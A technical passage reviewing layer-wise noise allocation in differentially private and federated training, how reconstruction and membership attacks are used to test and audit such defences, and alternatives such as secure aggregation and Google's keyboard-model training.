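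Minimising the total squared length of the noise gives budget shares proportional to $s_j\sqrt{d_j}$, which are 4%, 60% and 36% in the example. This noise total is a quarter of what equal noise produces. Tan and colleagues object that the rule gives larger shares to layers with large clipping bounds, so the noise on the other layers could overwhelm their signal. When all the bounds are equal, this rule and the square-root rule are the same.

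### Accuracy under the four rules

Tan and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with $\varepsilon = 3$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. In the federated tests, 500 simulated participants held uneven mixtures of classes, 10% of them took part in each round, and the privacy guarantee covered each participant's whole dataset. The table shows the best test accuracy (in %) when every layer had the same clipping bound. Under this condition, adding equal noise to every layer is the same as giving every layer an equal share of the budget.

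| Task | Equal noise or equal shares | Proportional to size | Square root of size | Whole gradient clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.16 | 98.13 | 98.34 | 98.24 |
| FashionMNIST | 85.53 | 85.58 | 86.23 | 86.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.44 | 56.14 | 58.35 | 59.30 |
| Federated MNIST | 93.85 | 93.66 | 94.86 | 95.20 |
| Federated FashionMNIST | 76.31 | 73.41 | 77.16 | 77.89 |

The square-root rule beat the other layer-wise rules on every task, though its lead over equal shares was usually about a point or less. The ordinary method, which clips the whole gradient once and adds equal noise, did better than the square-root rule on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, MNIST, the square-root rule led by 0.10 points, about the same as the spread between runs. The experiment supports using the square-root rule when each layer is clipped separately, but it gives little reason to clip that way.

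Tan and colleagues also report that their method beats the ordinary one in federated training, but they used the median-based clipping bounds, which have no formal guarantee. The square-root rule reached 95.42% on federated MNIST and 78.95% on federated FashionMNIST. The median bounds, as the paper defines them, add up to the total bound $S$, so their combined L2 norm is less than $S$. Part of the gain may therefore come from clipping the whole gradient more tightly, which also reduces the noise.

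### When separate clipping loses

*Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* examines this loss in larger models. The researchers trained a 2.8-million-parameter image network from scratch on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, to judge the sentiment of film reviews. They tuned the clipping bounds for every method. These are the accuracies in %:

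| Clipping | CIFAR-10, ε = 3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | Reviews, ε = 3 | Reviews, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole gradient, fixed bound | 63.1 | 73.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 |
| Each layer, fixed bounds | 60.6 | 67.8 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| Each layer, adaptive bounds | 63.7 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 92.4 |

Fixed bounds for each layer lower accuracy by up to six points. The researchers attribute this to how gradients change during training. Gradients are small in all layers at first, but later grow large in the layers near the input, so a fixed bound there removes more and more of the signal and distorts the relative sizes of the layers' gradients.

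Tan and colleagues explain the result by how the budget is divided among layers. Clipping the whole gradient implicitly gives each layer a share proportional to the squared length of its gradient, and these shares change with the gradients. Clipping each layer separately with equal noise matches this only if each layer's gradient has about the same length for every record and the defender sets the bounds in proportion to those lengths.

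Adaptive bounds restore the match. At each step, training counts how many records have a gradient shorter than layer $k$'s bound, adds noise to the count, and divides by the batch size to get an estimated fraction $\tilde b_k$. It then updates the bound:

$$C_k \leftarrow C_k \, e^{-0.3(\tilde b_k - q)},$$

where $q$ is the target fraction. If the target is 50% and 70% of the gradients are already short enough, the bound falls by about 6%.

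The counts use part of the same privacy budget, between 1% and 10% in the main experiments. With 50 layers and a noise multiplier of 1, using 1% of the budget for the counts adds noise with a standard deviation of 35 to each one. This is an error of 0.9 percentage points for a batch of 4,096 records, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, but 71 points for a hospital with a batch of 50, which makes the estimate useless. Adaptive bounds therefore need only a small share of the budget when batches are large, or when a trusted server adds noise to the combined count from many participants.

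Besides helping accuracy, clipping each layer separately reduces memory use, because training can clip a layer's gradients as soon as the backward pass reaches it instead of storing every record's full gradient. In the researchers' tests, private training then used about as much memory as ordinary training and ran less than 15% slower. On a phone, this efficiency may matter more than half a point of accuracy.

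Equal noise, equal shares and size-proportional shares gave similar accuracy on the film reviews when the bounds were adaptive, with equal noise slightly ahead. For this model, setting the bounds well mattered more than how the budget was divided among layers.

They still chose equal shares for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was spread over 16 graphics cards. Under equal shares, each card can calculate its own noise without knowing the other cards' clipping bounds. They fine-tuned small added modules to summarise conversations, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ the model scored 41.3 on ROUGE-L, compared with 39.4 for the largest GPT-2 fine-tuned without noise.

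### Which layers need the budget

A defender can also test which parts of the network are most harmed by noise. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this with ResNet-18 in *Differentially Private Neural Network Training Under the Hidden State Assumption*. Their method trains 40 auxiliary models without noise on separate portions of the data and adds noise only when merging them into the published model. The *hidden-state assumption* is that an attacker sees only the finished model, not the training steps before it.

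They grouped the layers into convolutional, normalisation and fully connected ones, and compared an even three-way split with three uneven ones. The table shows the results when they changed only the noise:

| Split (convolutional : normalisation : fully connected) | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ε | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 : 33 : 34 | 77.94% | 0.78 | 41.73% | 1.04 |
| 43 : 29 : 28 | 80.84% | 0.84 | 45.55% | 1.11 |
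| 29 : 43 : 28 | 78.97% | 0.84 | 43.13% | 1.11 |
| 29 : 29 : 42 | 78.43% | 0.85 | 41.45% | 1.12 |

Giving the convolutional layers 43% of the budget produced the highest accuracy on both datasets, even when Chen and colleagues also adjusted the clipping bounds. Every uneven split had a higher total ε than the even split, so the even split is not a fair baseline. The three uneven splits have almost the same ε, and among them the convolutional one is still the most accurate, by 1.9 to 4.1 points.

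Chen and colleagues say they gave the favoured group 1.25 times the share of each of the other two, which would be 38% of the budget. Their stated share of 43% instead corresponds to a factor of 1.5.

The size-based rules also give convolutional layers more of the budget, but by a much wider margin. These layers hold more than 99% of the weights in a standard ResNet-18, so the square-root rule, applied to the same three groups, would give them about 95% of the budget. Chen and colleagues tested factors only up to 2, which corresponds to a 50% share, so their experiment does not show whether 95% would be even better.

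Their ε values do not apply to a federation with an untrusted server, because the server sees the updates in every round. Membership attacks on the finished model succeeded about 56% of the time on CIFAR-10 under every split, but this does not show how much individual layers' updates leak.

### When accuracy and protection agree

A higher signal-to-noise ratio in one layer helps training, but it also helps an attacker who reads that layer. A budget allocation rule designed for accuracy may therefore protect the data well or poorly, depending on which layers are large and which ones leak.

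In the digit classifier from the first section, the largest layer is also the one that takes in the raw record, which can be recovered from it by division. The square-root rule gives the three layers 62%, 31% and 7% of the budget, and the size-proportional rule gives the first layer 79%. A schedule that protects the input by doubling the share at each layer would give 14%, 29% and 57%. With a total of $\varepsilon = 1$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the first layer alone has an ε of about 0.77 under the square-root rule and 0.35 under the doubling schedule.

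Text models have the same problem. GPT-2's embedding table holds about 31% of the model's weights, and its gradient can reveal the words in a batch. The table is by far the largest layer, so the size-proportional rule gives it the biggest share of the budget.

The two aims lead to more similar allocations in ResNet-18. The version for small images has 1,728 of its about 11 million weights in the first layer. If each layer is its own group, the square-root rule gives the first layer less than 0.4% of the budget, about a seventh of an equal share. An input-protecting schedule would also give it very little.

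The conflict returns in the layers just above it. These are also convolutional, the type of layer that Chen and colleagues found most sensitive to noise, so a schedule that gives little budget to layers near the input leaves them with more noise. Chen and colleagues treated convolutional layers at all depths as one group, so their experiment doesn't show how much the early ones contribute to that result. Other evidence suggests that the early layers matter. Fan and colleagues found that noise in the first layer of LeNet reduced accuracy more than noise in any other layer, and gradients near the input grow during training, so they need more room later on.

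The findings agree most clearly on the last layer, which reveals the label. Chen and colleagues found this layer largely insensitive to noise. A defender can therefore give it a small share of the budget, which hides the diagnosis better and probably reduces accuracy only slightly. However, in one of the four comparisons, extra budget for the fully connected layer helped more than extra budget for normalisation.

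### Rules based on importance to the prediction

Size is only a rough stand-in for usefulness. Phan, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Laplace Mechanism*, measured directly how much each part of the input contributes to the prediction. They divide the budget among input features, such as pixels, instead of layers:

1. They train a network on the data and use *layer-wise relevance propagation* to trace each prediction back through the network and divide it among the input features.
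2. They average each feature's relevance over all records and add noise, which uses a budget of $\varepsilon_1$.
3. They add noise to the features themselves. Feature $j$ gets a budget of $\varepsilon_j = \beta_j \varepsilon_2$, where $\beta_j$ is its noisy relevance divided by the average relevance.
4. They add noise to the part of the error function that depends on the labels, using a budget of $\varepsilon_3$.

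With relevances of 3, 2 and 1 and $\varepsilon_2 = 1$, the features get budgets of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so the least relevant feature gets three times as much noise as the most relevant one. The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, so the privacy guarantee has no δ term.

Phan and colleagues prove that the total privacy loss is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_3$, however many training steps are run, because they add noise only once, before training starts. But their calculation for step 2 assumes that adding or removing a record changes only that record's relevance. The network in step 1 is trained on the same records, so one record can change the network and therefore every other record's relevance. Training that network on public data would remove this problem.

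In a medical scan, the most relevant pixels are probably those that show the disease, so this rule adds the least noise to the most revealing part of the scan.

*LaDP-FL* applies the idea to layers but reverses it, adding noise only to the layers with large weights, which Li and colleagues treat as the important ones. They argue that an attacker needs the shared model's predictive ability to train an attack, so private information in a layer that hardly affects the predictions would be difficult to exploit. This argument applies at most to an attacker who works through the shared model, not to a server that reads the updates.

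Li and colleagues also write that a layer should ideally get more noise if it holds a lot of private information but has little effect on accuracy, though their selection rule does the opposite.

A defender can estimate each layer's importance on public rather than private data by adding the same relative noise to one layer at a time and recording the loss of accuracy. They can then give larger shares of the privacy budget to the layers where the loss is greatest.

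### Splitting ε equally among layers

Some recent schemes still divide the budget equally among layers. *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (Wei, Jammine and Nait-Abdesselam, 2026) divides the total ε by the number of rounds and then by the number of layers. In each round, every participant sets each layer's clipping bound to the median length of its own records' gradients, then adds Laplace noise proportional to that bound.

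The medians come from private data without added noise, so the privacy guarantee does not hold. Suppose five records have gradients of length 0.1 in one layer and five have gradients of length 10, so the median is 5.05. An eleventh record would lower the median to 0.1 if its gradient had length 0.1 and raise it to 10 if its gradient had length 10, so a single record can change the noise by a factor of 100.

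Wei and colleagues report that their method reaches an $R^2$ of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit, at an ε of 0.1, while a fixed clipping bound needs 0.4. The 0.1 seems to apply to one layer in one round. Training took 2,270 rounds, so the ε for a single layer would add up to 227, or about 34 with tighter accounting at $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

The only test of the method used a model with three parameters, which learned the formula $y = x_1 + x_2 + 1$. That model is too small to show a weakness of Laplace noise in large layers. The noise is scaled to a sensitivity measured by summing the absolute values of a gradient's entries, and in a layer with 10,000 weights that sum can be 100 times the gradient's Euclidean length.

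## Checking a layer-wise defence by attacking it

A privacy proof holds against every attacker only if the code does what the proof assumes. Even then, a per-record ε does little to prevent attribute inference. Attacks can test both the code and how well the defence resists attribute inference, provided the tester gives the attacker a fair chance of succeeding.

### The procedure

1. Write down who the attacker is, such as an honest-but-curious or a malicious server, and what it sees.
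2. Give the attacker the clipping bounds, noise levels and budget shares. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, likewise assume that the attacker knows the whole training algorithm, because secrecy about the method is poor protection.
3. Prepare two comparisons. The first is the same model with the same clipping bounds and total ε, but equal noise in every layer. The second is an attacker that never sees the update and guesses from general knowledge.
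4. Run reconstruction, attribute and membership attacks. Run each on all the layers together, on single layers, and on all the layers except the noisiest.
5. Report the worst record and the worst set of layers as well as the averages.
6. Measure the model's accuracy at the same noise levels.
7. Audit the code by estimating ε from attacks, as described at the end of this section.

Average accuracy can hide serious leaks. If a membership attack identifies 1% of patients with certainty and guesses for the rest, its accuracy is 50.5%, which looks harmless. It is more useful to measure the share of members the attack finds when it wrongly flags only 1% of non-members. With a noise multiplier of 1 for the whole update (ε = 4.4 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$), the best possible attack finds 9% of members. At ε = 1, it finds 2%. If a test finds clearly more than the limit for the claimed ε, the guarantee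 does not hold.

### An attacker that knows the shares

Ordinary gradient matching treats all layers alike, so the noisiest layers disturb it most. An attacker that knows the noise levels can minimise

$$\sum_l \frac{\lVert \hat g_l - g_l(x') \rVert^2}{\sigma_l^2},$$

where $\hat g_l$ is the noisy gradient of layer $l$ and $g_l(x')$ is the gradient of the guess. With Gaussian noise, the minimum is the guess that makes the observed update most likely. In the three-layer example with variances of 450, 42 and 240, the middle layer counts almost 11 times as much as the input layer. Valadi and colleagues already let their attack weight layers differently, as a setting to tune. An attacker who knows the shares has no need to tune it.

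A tester can overestimate a layer-wise defence by leaving out an attacker who accounts for the noise in each layer. Suppose the five-layer schedule, where each layer gets twice the share of the one before, has equal clipping bounds and ε = 4.4 for the whole update. A membership attacker who has the target record can compute its gradient and check how well the noisy update lines up with it. If the attacker counts all layers equally, the record's presence shifts the score by 0.65 standard deviations. If the attacker divides each layer's contribution by its noise variance, the shift is 1. With equal noise in every layer, the shift is 1 for both attackers. A tester who used only the first attacker could therefore conclude that the schedule had cut ε from 4.4 to about 2.7, when ε has not changed.

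For a particular record $x$, the best attacker's shift is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{\sum_l \frac{\lVert \bar g_l(x) \rVert^2}{\sigma_l^2}},$$

where $\bar g_l(x)$ is the record's clipped gradient in layer $l$. A participant can calculate this for all its own records without running an attack. It should keep the results to itself, because they come from private data.

Two divisions with the same ε can give quite different results. In the three-layer example, the shift for a record with clipped lengths of 1, 4 and 6 rises from 0.56 under equal noise to 0.73 under the shares that protect the input. For a record with lengths of 3, 0 and 12, it falls from 0.95 to 0.79. The change moves risk from one patient to another, so the tester needs to find the worst record under each division.

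In an attribute attack, the attacker's classifier should train on gradients that carry the same noise as the real updates, with each layer rescaled by its noise level. It should also receive the updates from every round, because averaging 100 rounds reduces the noise tenfold while the attribute stays the same. A noise schedule can work well against one kind of attack and badly against another. Mo and colleagues found that noise on the early layers reduced reconstruction most, and noise on the late layers reduced attribute leakage.

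### Attacking the update that was sent

Li and colleagues, who reconstructed text from single layers of BERT, also tested differential privacy as a defence. They clipped gradients to a length of 1, trained for two passes over a film-review dataset at four noise levels, and attacked updates computed from one sentence. The table shows the attack's ROUGE-L scores and the model's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the truth.

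| Noise multiplier | ε | Attack on the whole gradient | Attack on the transformer layers | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $2 \times 10^8$ | 68.3 | 65.9 | 0.773 |
| 0.1 | 575 | 68.3 | 64.4 | 0.709 |
| 0.3 | 9.38 | 66.8 | 66.5 | 0.285 |
| 0.5 | 1.87 | 64.9 | 70.5 | 0 |

At the highest noise level the model was useless, with an F1 score of 0.675, which a model would get by labelling every review positive when 51% of them are. Yet the attack on the whole gradient had lost only 3.4 points. Li and colleagues conclude that differential privacy offers limited protection.

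That conclusion depends on whether the gradients they attacked carried the noise. They do not say, though they describe the noise as part of training the model. Judging by the numbers, the attack seems to have used clean gradients from models trained with noise. BERT has 109 million weights, so noise of 0.5 per weight has a total length of about 5,200, against at most 1 for the clipped gradient. The attack compares the directions of gradients, and the noisy gradient would be almost perpendicular to the true one. Fifty times more noise should have made the attack fail, but the score for the transformer layers went up.

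One result fits this explanation less well. Li and colleagues report a score of 85.6 on the same dataset without any defence, so something lowered the attack's score by 17 points at the lowest noise level. Noise in the attacked gradients could have caused that drop, but then the next fifty-fold increase in noise should have lowered the score by far more than 3.4 points.

If the gradients had no added noise, the experiment did not test differential privacy, because a participant who sends a gradient without noise has no finite ε. If they were noisy, 1.87 is still the wrong ε for this attack. That figure covers two passes over the data and must include a reduction in ε for random selection, since one gradient with a noise multiplier of 0.5 has an ε of about 9.7 at the paper's δ of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The reduction does not apply here because the attacker knew that the gradient came from exactly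 one sentence. A tester can avoid having to work out whether the gradients were noisy by saving the message that the participant's software sends and attacking that.

### Image scores and failed attacks

Scores such as SSIM and PSNR summarise a whole image, but the secret may be only a small part of it. Balle and colleagues give the example of a car's licence plate, which an attack might recover while getting the background wrong. They treat the threshold for a successful reconstruction as a policy question and would set it at the lowest leakage that would seriously harm the person. For a medical scan, that might be a legible name in the corner or the outline of a tumour.

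A score also needs a reference point. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) plots two next to its results. An attack has come very close to the original image if its error is smaller than the average distance from an image to its nearest neighbour in the dataset, and it has recovered little if its error is near the distance between two images of random noise. The score of the attacker that never sees the update is a third reference point, which matters most when the attack uses an image generator or a language model.

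A failed attack may only mean that the tester chose the wrong attack. Hayes and colleagues tried several against the same private training method. An attack that used only the finished model failed at every reasonable ε. One that matched the noisy gradients of all the training steps began to work at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. A third attack, which picks the right image from a shortlist, came close to the theoretical limit at ε = 1, 10 and 100. A tester who had tried only the first two might have wrongly concluded that an ε of 50 was safe.

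The tester should therefore first run each attack on the same model without noise. If an attack fails there too, its failure against the defence is not evidence that the defence works. As a second check, the tester can use Valadi and colleagues' diagnostic, which follows the path from random noise to the true image. It takes about 4,000 forward and backward passes, compared with about 10,000 for one attack and 100,000 for an attack with a search over its settings. A participant can run it on the noisy update, using the weighted distance above.

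### What theory allows at a given ε

Balle and colleagues start from an *informed adversary*, who knows every training record except one and tries to reconstruct that one. Let κ be the attacker's chance of success before seeing anything, using the best fixed guess, and γ the chance after seeing the output. If the training is ε-differentially private with $\delta = 0$, then

$$\gamma \le \kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}.$$

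An attacker guessing a four-digit licence number starts with a one in 10,000 chance of being right. At ε = 4, that chance can rise to at most 0.55%. An ε far too large to hide membership can therefore still prevent reconstruction if the attacker starts out uncertain enough. Balle and colleagues prove that if the attacker knows only a limit on the record's length, reconstruction stays extremely unlikely as long as ε grows more slowly than the number of values in the record. They also prove the converse result that a procedure must be differentially private if it sufficiently protects against attackers who are deciding between any two candidate records.

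Hayes and colleagues derive a tighter bound directly from the noise. If every round uses every record, it reduces to

$$\gamma \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa) + \frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}\right),$$

where $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ is the combined noise multiplier over all layers and rounds. These are the resulting limits at $\delta = 10^{-5}$:

| What the attacker wants to know | Before | ε = 1 | ε = 4.4 | ε = 10 |
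|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two sexes | 50% | 61% | 84% | 98% |
| Which of ten diagnoses | 10% | 16% | 39% | 76% |
| A four-digit licence number | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 4.3% |
| Which of a million photos | 0.0001% | 0.0004% | 0.009% | 0.3% |

The main danger in judging a defence by reconstructed images is that the most sensitive fact about a patient may have only a few possible values, which makes it easier to infer than an image. At ε = 10, a diagnosis is not safe even though a photo is fairly safe.

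The shortlist attack that nearly reaches this bound is simple enough to include in any test:

1. The attacker draws up a list of candidate records, one of which is the target.
2. It subtracts the gradients of the records it already knows from each noisy update.
3. For each candidate, it computes the clipped gradient at that round's weights and takes the inner product with what is left of the update. A candidate that lines up with the update gets a high value.
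4. It adds up these values over the rounds and picks the candidate with the highest total.

Against a layer-wise defence, the attacker should also divide each layer's contribution by the variance of the noise added to that layer. The attack involves no search, so it cannot get stuck.

The same ε can allow different amounts of reconstruction. Hayes and colleagues fixed ε at 4 over 100 steps, gave the attacker ten candidate records to choose from, and varied the probability that a step used each record. At a probability of 1%, the upper bound on the attack's success rate was about 20%, and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. At 99%, the figures were 35% and 32%. A report on a defence should therefore state the noise multiplier, the selection probability and the number of rounds along with ε. If the noise protects whole participants, the limit on reconstruction is weaker against a server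 that knows who took part in each round.

*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (2022) proves a different kind of bound, a lower limit on the attacker's average pixel error. The proofs do not fully cover real attackers, who use prior knowledge such as the smoothness of natural images. Hayes and colleagues found that one of these limits was far below the error of their best image-matching attack, so they could not use it to determine whether a better attack existed.

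### Very large budgets in medical imaging

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024), tested how much noise is needed to stop reconstruction in practice. Their attacker is a malicious server that chooses the network's architecture and sets the batch size to one, so it can read each image directly from the gradient. A reconstruction counts as successful if its SSIM with the original exceeds 0.8. The table shows the results on 10,015 photos of skin lesions, where the model had to decide whether a lesion needed immediate treatment.

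| ε | Model's MCC | Limit for an attacker who has the image | Limit for an attacker who does not | Success of the real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 20 | 42.8% | 22.3% | 0.78% | 0% |
| $10^9$ | 52.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| No noise | 51.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With an ε of a billion, the model was as good as one trained without noise, and the attack still recovered nothing. Results were similar for 1.3 million radiology images and for 131 CT scans of the liver. On the liver scans, a strict budget of ε = 20 reduced the model's overlap with the true tumour outlines to 5.6%, compared with 29.7% at a billion and 28.4% without noise. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent.

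A privacy budget of a billion meant a noise multiplier of 0.02 for the skin photos. Even this little noise can hide pixels, because the gradient is spread over so many weights. If one unit reads a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels, a gradient of length 1 averages 0.0026 per weight, an eighth of the noise. However, an attacker could average blocks of 64 neighbouring pixels and bring the noise down to the size of the signal. The resulting coarse picture would fail the SSIM threshold but might still show the shape of a lesion. A malicious server could also send the same rigged weights over many rounds and average the noise away.

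In the 2023 preprint *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, Ziller and colleagues built their test on attacks designed to recover inputs perfectly from clean gradients. *DAGER*, another exact attack, also failed under tiny amounts of noise until *TIGER* improved on it. Ziller and colleagues warn that future attacks could come closer to the theoretical limit and that their results do not justify arbitrarily large privacy budgets. They recommend differential privacy with a very large ε only when the alternative is no privacy protection at all.

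Ziller and colleagues calculated ε per image, but some patients in the radiology dataset contributed several images, so the protection for those patients is weaker than the stated ε.

### Whether reconstruction justifies moving the budget

Hayes and colleagues' bound on reconstruction by an attacker who reads all the layers depends on the noise only through $\sigma_{\text{total}}$. Giving the input layer a smaller share of the same total budget therefore does not lower the bound. At ε = 1, that attacker has at most a 0.03% chance of finding a four-digit number, however the budget is divided.

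So there is little reason to give the early layers a smaller share of the privacy budget to protect image pixels. A small total ε already prevents reconstruction, and in the medical experiments the noise stopped the attack even at a very large ε, without any special treatment of the first layers. Since noise near the input tends to reduce accuracy the most, a defender protecting pixels would do better to choose the shares for accuracy.

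The case for moving the budget between layers is stronger when the total ε is too large to give a useful bound and the tester knows of an attack that depends on particular layers. Text is the clearest example, because *DAGER* and *TIGER* work from the early layers' gradients and nobody has shown that Ziller and colleagues' result carries over to language models. Only attack tests can then justify the move, so the weighted attacks and the tests on subsets of layers are essential. Extra noise on the layers that most reveal an attribute may also help, because a per-record ε protects attributes poorly.

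### Estimating ε from attacks

*Privacy auditing* turns an attack into a measurement of ε. The auditor runs the participant's code many times, with and without one chosen record, called a *canary*, and lets a membership attack guess which runs included it. Differential privacy limits how well any attack can do. If the attack detects the canary in a fraction TPR of the runs that include it, and raises a false alarm in a fraction FPR of the others, then

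$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

If the estimate exceeds the ε that the defender claims, the proof or the code is wrong.

The estimate is a lower bound, often a loose one. Suppose the true ε is 4.4 and the auditor makes 1,000 runs with the canary and 1,000 without. The best attack, set to raise few false alarms, might detect the canary 159 times and raise 23 false alarms. After allowing for chance at 95% confidence, the formula gives only ε ≥ 1.4. If the auditor assumes the noise is Gaussian, they can estimate the noise multiplier from the same counts, which raises the bound to about 3.0. Even a perfect attack cannot establish more than ε ≥ 5.6 with this many runs, so a result of 5.6 may mean there is no protection.

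The leakage that an audit of a layer-wise scheme can detect depends on the canary. A canary whose gradient lies entirely in the input layer tests only that layer's budget. In the three-layer example, the audit would suggest an ε of at most 0.5, although the whole update has an ε of 4.4. To test the total, the canary has to reach the clipping bound in every layer. The auditor can insert such a gradient directly, without finding a real record that produces it.

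An audit's result also depends on the data surrounding the canary. For the scheme of Meng and colleagues, an audit with the earlier example's batch of 99 matching gradients and one outlier would detect the outlier in every run, even if the noise were large enough for an ε of 4.4. An audit with ordinary photos would probably find nothing. An auditor therefore has to read the code for anything that depends on private data, such as medians, layer weights or thresholds, and design a canary to disturb it. *LaDP-FL* would be easier to audit because it sends some layers without noise, so any canary that changes one of those layers can be detected.

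The test attack should use the same information as the real attacker. Hayes and colleagues note that membership attacks on the full sequence of noisy gradients can come close to the theoretical ε, while the finished model alone sometimes has a stronger guarantee. An audit of only the finished model could therefore pass a defence whose updates leak much more to the server.

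## Encryption, secure hardware and secure aggregation instead of layer-wise noise

Layer-wise noise protects an update that the server can read. If the server cannot read individual updates, training needs much less noise for the same privacy guarantee. Participants can hide their updates with masks, encryption or protected hardware. Some defences hide only chosen layers or weights, and their protection is limited because the server can still read the rest of the update.

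### Masks that cancel in the sum

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a widely used protocol for secure aggregation. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a *mask*, for every weight. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to add up their updates to one weight, rounded to the whole numbers 5, 12 and 8. They calculate modulo 100, so every result is a number from 0 to 99. A and B share the mask 61, A and C share 30, and B and C share 87.

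| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +61 +30 | 96 |
| B | 12 | −61 +87 | 38 |
| C | 8 | −30 −87 | 91 |

The server adds 96, 38 and 91 to get 225, which modulo 100 is 25, the true sum. It can't learn anything else about the updates from these numbers, because any three updates that add up to 25 could have produced them with other masks. Real systems usually calculate modulo a number of at least $2^{32}$. At that size, according to *DisAgg* (2026), rounding the weights hardly affects the model.

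If hospital C loses its connection before sending, the masks no longer cancel. The server adds 96 and 38 and gets 34 modulo 100, but the two remaining updates add up to 17. Participants share pieces of the secrets used to generate their masks with one another in advance, so that the others can help the server remove the uncancelled masks. Bonawitz and colleagues prove that the updates stay private whichever users drop out, against both an honest-but-curious and a malicious server.

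The protocol adds no noise, so it barely reduces accuracy, but it increases communication. A related design in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* multiplies traffic by 1.73 for 1,024 users and about a million weights. In the 2017 protocol, each participant's work also grows in proportion to the number of participants. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* sharply reduces this growth.

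The larger obstacle in practice has been that phones must stay online for several rounds of messages. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a protocol in which each phone sends its data in a single message. Small committees of phones later help decrypt only the noisy total. Google is using the protocol for statistics about Android's safety features, not for training models.

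### What the sum still reveals

Secure aggregation hides who contributed what, but a sum of gradients is still the gradient of one large batch. If 16 participants each compute one gradient from eight sentences, the server receives the gradient of 128 sentences. *DAGER* and the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues can recover text from batches of that size on at least some models.

A malicious server can try to make the sum contain only one person's update. It sends the target the normal model and everyone else a model whose ReLU units never fire. The others' gradients are then zero in the layers below those units, so the sum there is the target's own gradient, even though the masks still work. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2022), cited by the reconstruction attack paper *ARES* (2026), covers this attack. Participants can prevent it by checking that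 they all received the same weights, for example by comparing a short fingerprint of the model. That check does not help if the server invents most of the participants, because it can subtract their updates from the sum.

Masks also do nothing to limit what the shared model reveals to the other participants.

### Adding the noise inside the sum

In *distributed differential privacy*, each participant adds a small part of the noise to its update, and secure aggregation shows the server only the sum, which contains all the noise. The first section's example had 100 participants, a clipping bound of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 4.84 on the sum. Each participant can add noise with a tenth of that standard deviation, 0.484, because the variances add up: $100 \times 0.484^2 = 4.84^2$. The average then has no more noise than it would with a trusted server.

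The guarantee now depends on the masks and on the other participants adding their noise. If the server could read a single update with noise of standard deviation 0.484, the ε for that participant would be about 25. If half of the participants leave out their noise, the standard deviation of the sum's noise falls to 3.43, and the exact ε rises from 0.75 to 1.1. A careful design therefore has participants add somewhat more noise than they would need if everyone added their share.

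The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit points out that this noise also protects the trained model, even if whoever combines the updates is malicious. Scarlet Pets, one of the winning teams in a British and American privacy competition, used a variant.

Participants can still divide the budget among layers. Each of the $n$ participants adds noise of $\sigma_l/\sqrt{n}$ to layer $l$, and the inequality for layer-wise noise then applies to the sum.

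### Google's keyboard models

Google partly uses this approach to train the next-word models of its Gboard keyboard. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, report differential privacy guarantees for more than 30 models, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. Each guarantee is per user and covers everything one person's device contributed over the whole training run.

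Reaching the lowest ε required an unusually large number of phones. For Brazilian Portuguese, more than 12,000 devices took part in each round, and each could take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. In Spain, which has fewer users, the first model had an ε of 8.9, and later improvements reduced it to 3.42.

In these models the server adds the noise. At the time, only the Spanish model for Spain and the English model for the United States also used secure aggregation. Users of the other models had to trust Google not to look at their updates before combining them.

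The newest version, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), moves the training off the phone. It relies on *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The hardware can also prove which program is running there.

1. The phone checks a public log that lists the exact programs allowed to use its data.
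2. It encrypts its training data, not a gradient, and uploads it.
3. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, releases the decryption key only to the listed programs.
4. The program trains the model, adds the noise and releases only the noisy result.

With all the data available in advance, the program can spread out each phone's contributions. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, no phone contributed more than three times, compared with up to eight in the old system. For the same privacy budget, the noise multiplier fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

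Google tested the new English model on 3.5 million devices. It matched the production model on typing speed and on how often people corrected its suggestions. Daly and colleagues report a budget of 0.215 instead of 0.641. These are values of ρ in *zero-concentrated differential privacy*, which bounds the Rényi divergence at every order α by ρα. With $\delta = 10^{-10}$ and the standard conversion, they correspond to an ε of about 4.3 and 7.8 respectively, so the threefold reduction in ρ lowers ε by a little under half.

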